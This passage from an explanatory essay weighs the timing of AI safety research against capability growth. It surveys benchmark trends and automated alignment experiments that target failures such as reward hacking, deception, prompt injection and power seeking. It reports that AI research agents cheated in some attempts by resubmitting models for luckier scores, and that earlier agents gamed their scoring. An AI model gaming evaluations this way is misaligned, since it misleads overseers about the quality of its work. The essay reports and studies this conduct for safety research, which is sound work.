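Early knowledge protects against more of the danger still ahead, and early safety work also costs customers less. The computing power they give up becomes more valuable as the total grows and AI models improve, while a given share of it always buys the same amount of safety knowledge. For safety's share to rise relative to customers' share, the productivity of safety research must grow faster each month than

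h/A + G/2 − r + q/2

where h is the current monthly hazard, A is the hazard still ahead, G is the growth rate of computing power, r is the discount rate and q is the growth rate of model quality. The halves appear because Gan measures the value of services by the square root of their quantity. G/2 − r alone is 5.5% a month, and the other terms only raise the requirement. If productivity grows with capability, it must rise more than 3.2-fold over the takeoff before waiting can be better. Anyone who expects AI to transform safety research during those months might expect a much larger rise than that.

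The result also depends partly on how Gan values customers' losses. In growth models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner, people put more into safety as they become richer, because they value extra consumption less. Gan's model lacks this effect because it weights services the same at every date, apart from that small discount.

Early research protects more of the takeoff when the danger is spread across it, even if a single random breakthrough would remove all the danger. Randomness therefore doesn't explain why Gan's answer differs from the neutral one. Suppose the danger in the shared case is equally likely to strike at any time during the ten years, instead of in year ten. Even effort then gives a 21% chance of a breakthrough before the danger strikes. Doing all the work in the first five years raises this to 30%, and doing it in the last five lowers it to 11%.

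## What the evidence says about smooth capability and uneven safety progress

The shared case assumes that everyone knows when AI will become dangerous but not when someone will solve safety. Researchers can check the first assumption against years of measurements. The second is harder to test because they can count the faults they have fixed but can't measure how much catastrophic risk remains.

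### Capability and its inputs

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 166 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. The best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so the gap between first and third place equals about three months of progress.

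METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI's capability by how long the tasks it can complete take a person. Its original chart showed this "time horizon" doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, updates the chart with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year would take 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months.

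These trends depend heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they greatly overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. Inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If AI needs good judgment to cause a catastrophe, the danger date could be later than these trends suggest.

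Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, on the assumption of "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability won't make large jumps while inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. They think AI progress has looked continuous so far. If AI instead went in one step from chatbots to making all human labour obsolete, they think developers would very probably have missed some major problem. Continuity lets developers test their methods on each generation of AI and prepare for the next few increases in scale, rather than for AI of unlimited power.

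Shah and colleagues don't assume any limit on how much capability can grow in a year. They find it plausible that AI will automate research, which would produce better AI that could automate still more research. Capability could then rise smoothly with its inputs while those inputs grew faster and faster.

### Capability and the calendar

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than it did before. A 30-point gain would have taken nearly four years at the earlier pace and now takes two.

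Another acceleration may have followed. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was sure that faster growth in compute didn't explain the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but called that figure very uncertain.

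Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The estimate also covers only well-defined tasks. If it is roughly right, experts failed to predict the change. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

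The next table applies METR's range to the shared case, assuming that every developer speeds up by the same factor from now on and that safety research doesn't speed up.

| Speed of capability growth | Danger date | Chance of a breakthrough in time | Arrival rate that would restore the 39% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 years | 39% | 0.05 |
| 1.3 times | 7.7 years | 32% | 0.065 |
| 2 times | 5 years | 22% | 0.10 |
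| 3 times | 3.3 years | 15% | 0.15 |

Every row has the same ten doublings of effective compute before the danger date. Even if forecasters knew that number exactly, they could still be wrong about the date by a factor of three. They don't know it exactly, because nobody has established which level of capability is dangerous. An error in this threshold matters less when growth is faster. A tenfold error moves the date by 3.3 years if effective compute doubles every year, but by 1.7 years if it doubles every six months.

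T is therefore better described as a range than a date, and the range needs regular updates. A pause would also be easier to time by measured capability than by date.

### Looking for a trend in safety

Safety research has no widely used equivalent of Epoch's index, so the closest thing to a trend is a list of dated results. Some well-known ones have come at fairly regular intervals. In 2023, researchers introduced a simpler way to train models on people's preferences and began testing how well monitoring could contain a model deliberately working against them. In 2024, a study found that a single direction in a language model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses a request. In 2025, researchers released Petri, a tool that tests a model's behaviour in simulated conversations.

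Catastrophic risk may not fall steadily even when results arrive steadily, because some results reveal new problems. In one study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of AI agents found more effective solutions than single agents but behaved less well. It is also hard to tell how important a recent result is. ReLU, for example, was neglected for a long time.

The best news for AI safety may have come from outside safety research. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recounts that in 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever learn human values. The most advanced systems then often learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. Developers later found that training language models on huge amounts of human writing gave them a fairly good understanding of those values. Few people had planned on this, so it looks more like a lucky jump than a product of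 steady work. But a model can understand human values without acting on them, so this advance may not have removed much of the risk.

The record is therefore consistent with frequent small advances in fixing known faults, and perhaps one large, unplanned jump. It doesn't show whether another jump is necessary.

### Fifteen years without a solution

Suppose researchers have spent about 15 years looking for a complete solution to alignment. Under the memoryless model, the chance of finding nothing in that time is e^(−15λ). This falls to 5% when

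λ = ln(20) / 15 ≈ 0.2

so statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the arrival rate is below 0.2 a year. An average wait of under five years now looks unlikely. The failure says very little about how much longer than five years the wait might be.

| Arrival rate | Average wait | Chance of 15 years without success | Chance of success in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 years | 5% | 86% |
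| 0.1 | 10 years | 22% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 47% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 100 years | 86% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 99% | 1% |

The shared case's rate of 0.05 fits this history well, but a rate of 0.01 fits it even better. Fifteen years without success are only about 1.8 times as likely at the lower rate, so they are weak evidence for choosing between the two. Yet the chance of success by year ten is four times as high at the higher rate.

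The upper limit of 0.2 a year holds only if search effort has been constant. If the field's effort has grown by 25% a year, the past 15 years of work equal only 4.3 years at today's level. If the arrival rate is proportional to effort, today's rate could be as high as 0.69. If the useful search began only five years ago, when researchers first had sufficiently capable language models to study, the limit is 0.6. In both cases, the lack of a solution so far is consistent with finding one within a couple of years.

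The multi-step model gives a similarly weak result. With four equal steps, 15 years without a complete solution suggest that the whole sequence takes at least 7.7 years on average. Researchers could learn more by counting completed steps, but only if they agreed on what the steps were.

### Safety progress that money can buy

Some safety work does respond predictably to effort. Chen and colleagues gave the cheap AI researchers described earlier ten known alignment failures to fix in small language models. A team of five worked on one failure for up to 48 hours. Each researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model on one chip and had a separate program score the result. It could then read what the others had tried and start again.

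The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests of each failure using a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

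| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Gives in to disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets demographic groups affect its answers | 60% |
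| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Sounds confident when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Each AI researcher costs about $4 an hour, so a full run costs at most $960, not including the chips.

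For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The AI researchers beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the people had no chance to test and improve their ideas, while the AI researchers tried roughly 150 methods for each failure. Picking the method with the highest of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good that method is. If all 150 were equally good, the highest score would on average exceed the method's true quality by more than 2.5 standard deviations of the noise.

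Anthropic says in its summary that AI researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. These figures compare the best AI methods with the average human idea. The best human idea that preserved the model's abilities closed about 51%.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its work closed 65% of the gap across all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. A model can therefore help align a somewhat stronger successor, at least against failures that people already know how to measure.

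These results are good evidence for the steady view of such failures, but weaker evidence that AI can supply a missing insight. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods adapted the same published technique. Suggestions from human researchers didn't help, which could mean that the AI researchers already had enough ideas or that these tasks didn't need exceptional ones.

Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may also improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on it is harder to get. Testing 150 methods on five chips takes 15 hours if each test lasts half an hour, but 60 days if the failure appears only after an AI agent has worked for two days.

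The AI researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score. None of the winning methods came from these attempts. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap on one alignment task but found ways to game the scoring, according to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026). Cheating would be much harder to catch in research without an automatic score.

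### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model's data has changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that Chen and colleagues used. They had six days, $3,000 per paper to run the model and a separate budget for computing. The unpublished papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

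The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 and were clearly rejected. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, which surprised most of the collaborators the team had surveyed beforehand. But the agents failed at deciding what the experiments meant and what to do next. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing direction.

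Both agents spent less than half of their model budget, so a larger budget alone probably wouldn't have fixed the papers. That fits the earlier suggestion that β is low when AI systems have to find new ideas.

The study is small, and its reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but neither model is the strongest available today. METR's November test suggests that the weakness hasn't disappeared, though designing evaluations is only one kind of research. The two studies show that success at scored safety tasks is a poor guide to success at choosing what to study, but they don't show that AI can't have an important idea.

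### Insights that a computer can check

Mathematics lets us study insight separately from the difficulty of judging it. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five AI models attempted 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, picked them for their difficulty and interest. The models had to write each proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

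GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solution.

The results of repeated attempts varied widely between problems. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved the other three in four out of ten attempts. On most of the remaining problems, 172 attempts produced no solutions. If luck alone explained these differences, the successes would have been spread across more problems. A given model seems able to solve only a minority of the problems, so making more attempts soon stops helping.

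A better model can bring new problems within reach. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's single release of more than 700 proofs. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof's 17 million lines of Lean with several checking programs. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems solved within a few months by AI, or by people with heavy AI help.

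This burst also complicates the case for smooth capability growth. Astra was only two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, but it solved conjectures that Fable 5.1 couldn't. If the danger date depends on one particular ability, that date could come suddenly even while the index rises smoothly.

The results are encouraging for safety because they weaken the claim that money and compute can't produce deep insights. But even within mathematics, there is reason for caution. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call the successes that AI companies announce "a numerator without a denominator", because the companies rarely say how many problems they tried or what the attempts cost. They also note that a small change in known methods may solve even a famous problem, so a solution need not contain an important new idea.

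The larger difficulty is that nobody has written alignment as a statement that Lean could check. A proof about a simplified AI system might be correct but leave out whatever makes the real system dangerous. Even in mathematics, people can misunderstand what a computer has verified. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about how fluids flow, didn't match the accompanying paper, although Hansen thought the Lean code did solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). A similar mismatch in safety could lead people to trust a guarantee they don't have.

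*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares ten research areas on how easily AI could speed them up. Training efficiency scores 9.1 out of 10 for quality of feedback, while alignment theory scores 1.4. The five capability areas average 6.5 across all seven factors, and the five safety areas average 5.2. The scores are largely one person's judgments after about a week's work, and the result is sensitive to how the factors are weighted.

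One reader reasonably objected that as AI systems take on longer tasks, testing whether a new one is better will take longer, which could slow capability research. Many alignment experiments would still take only minutes or hours, so the advantage that capability research has today may shrink.

### How hard experts think alignment is

A diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic puts the possible difficulty of alignment on a scale with five marks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is an unsolved question in computer science, roughly whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

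The marks differ in the kind of work involved as well as the amount. In one rough comparison, based largely on estimates by AI models, steam-engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and the rocketry that led to Apollo took about 3.5 million. A solution to P versus NP might take only 6,000 to 60,000, about as much as steam-engine safety. But steam engines became safer through better valves, materials and inspections, along with a new science of heat, whereas P versus NP may need a completely new way of thinking. A government could pay for another Apollo programme, but more funding might not produce that kind of insight.

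By the same estimates, people have put 3,600 to 27,000 person-years into AI safety. By this comparison, alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety but easier than the Apollo program, and perhaps 10% to 20% complete. Anyone who thinks alignment resembles P versus NP would reject that percentage, because most of the work so far might contribute nothing to the key insight.

Some researchers have become much more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that progress has been smooth enough for developers to fail many times and learn from their failures. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even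 if alignment makes no further progress. In the models, this is like assuming that most of the safety breakthrough has already happened.

Others think the main test is still to come. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Greenblatt says methods for this have worked better than he expected, but that much of this will stop working once models are far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky still fears there won't be enough time to learn from failures.

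Much of this disagreement is about whether methods that work today will keep working. If they will, the falling failure rates on today's models are real progress towards safety, and the steady model is appropriate. Otherwise, researchers could fix every known fault and still lack the insight they needed at the start.

Effort and politics also affect these estimates. Greenblatt thinks that international coordination and heavy investment could cut the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to 7%, and that the risk depends strongly on how hard people try. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. He says they need to make their systems millions of times safer to match the standards for other dangers, such as nuclear reactors. Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. None of these figures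 is an estimate of λ, since companies could fail to use a solution that exists.

### Telling the models apart

Researchers could look for different patterns as AI becomes more capable.

| Model | Observations that would support it | Observations that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Known methods keep reducing failures on each new generation, including kinds of failure that nobody trained against | Methods that worked for years stop working when models pass some level of ability |
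| Single breakthrough | Years of effort leave a central problem untouched, then one idea removes many different failures at once | Many unrelated improvements each remove part of the same serious risk |
| Multi-step | Experts agree on the missing steps in advance, and each discovery makes the next one possible to look for | A solution arrives without the supposed steps, or experts keep changing the list |

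Good data could quickly distinguish some of these models. In the earlier example, a year with no advance has a probability of under 1% if five small advances arrive in an average year, but 93% if progress comes as one halving of the risk every 14 years on average. One such year would therefore be strong evidence for rare jumps, if people had a trustworthy measure of the remaining risk.

Safety researchers don't have a trend they can rely on, but they could test how well they understand safety. Chen and colleagues suggest using earlier generations of models to predict which new or rare failures the next generation will show. If these predictions are accurate several times in a row, including for systems that outperform people, researchers will have much better reason to trust a trend in safety. A falling count of known faults will be weak evidence of safety if each generation still brings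 serious failures that nobody predicted.
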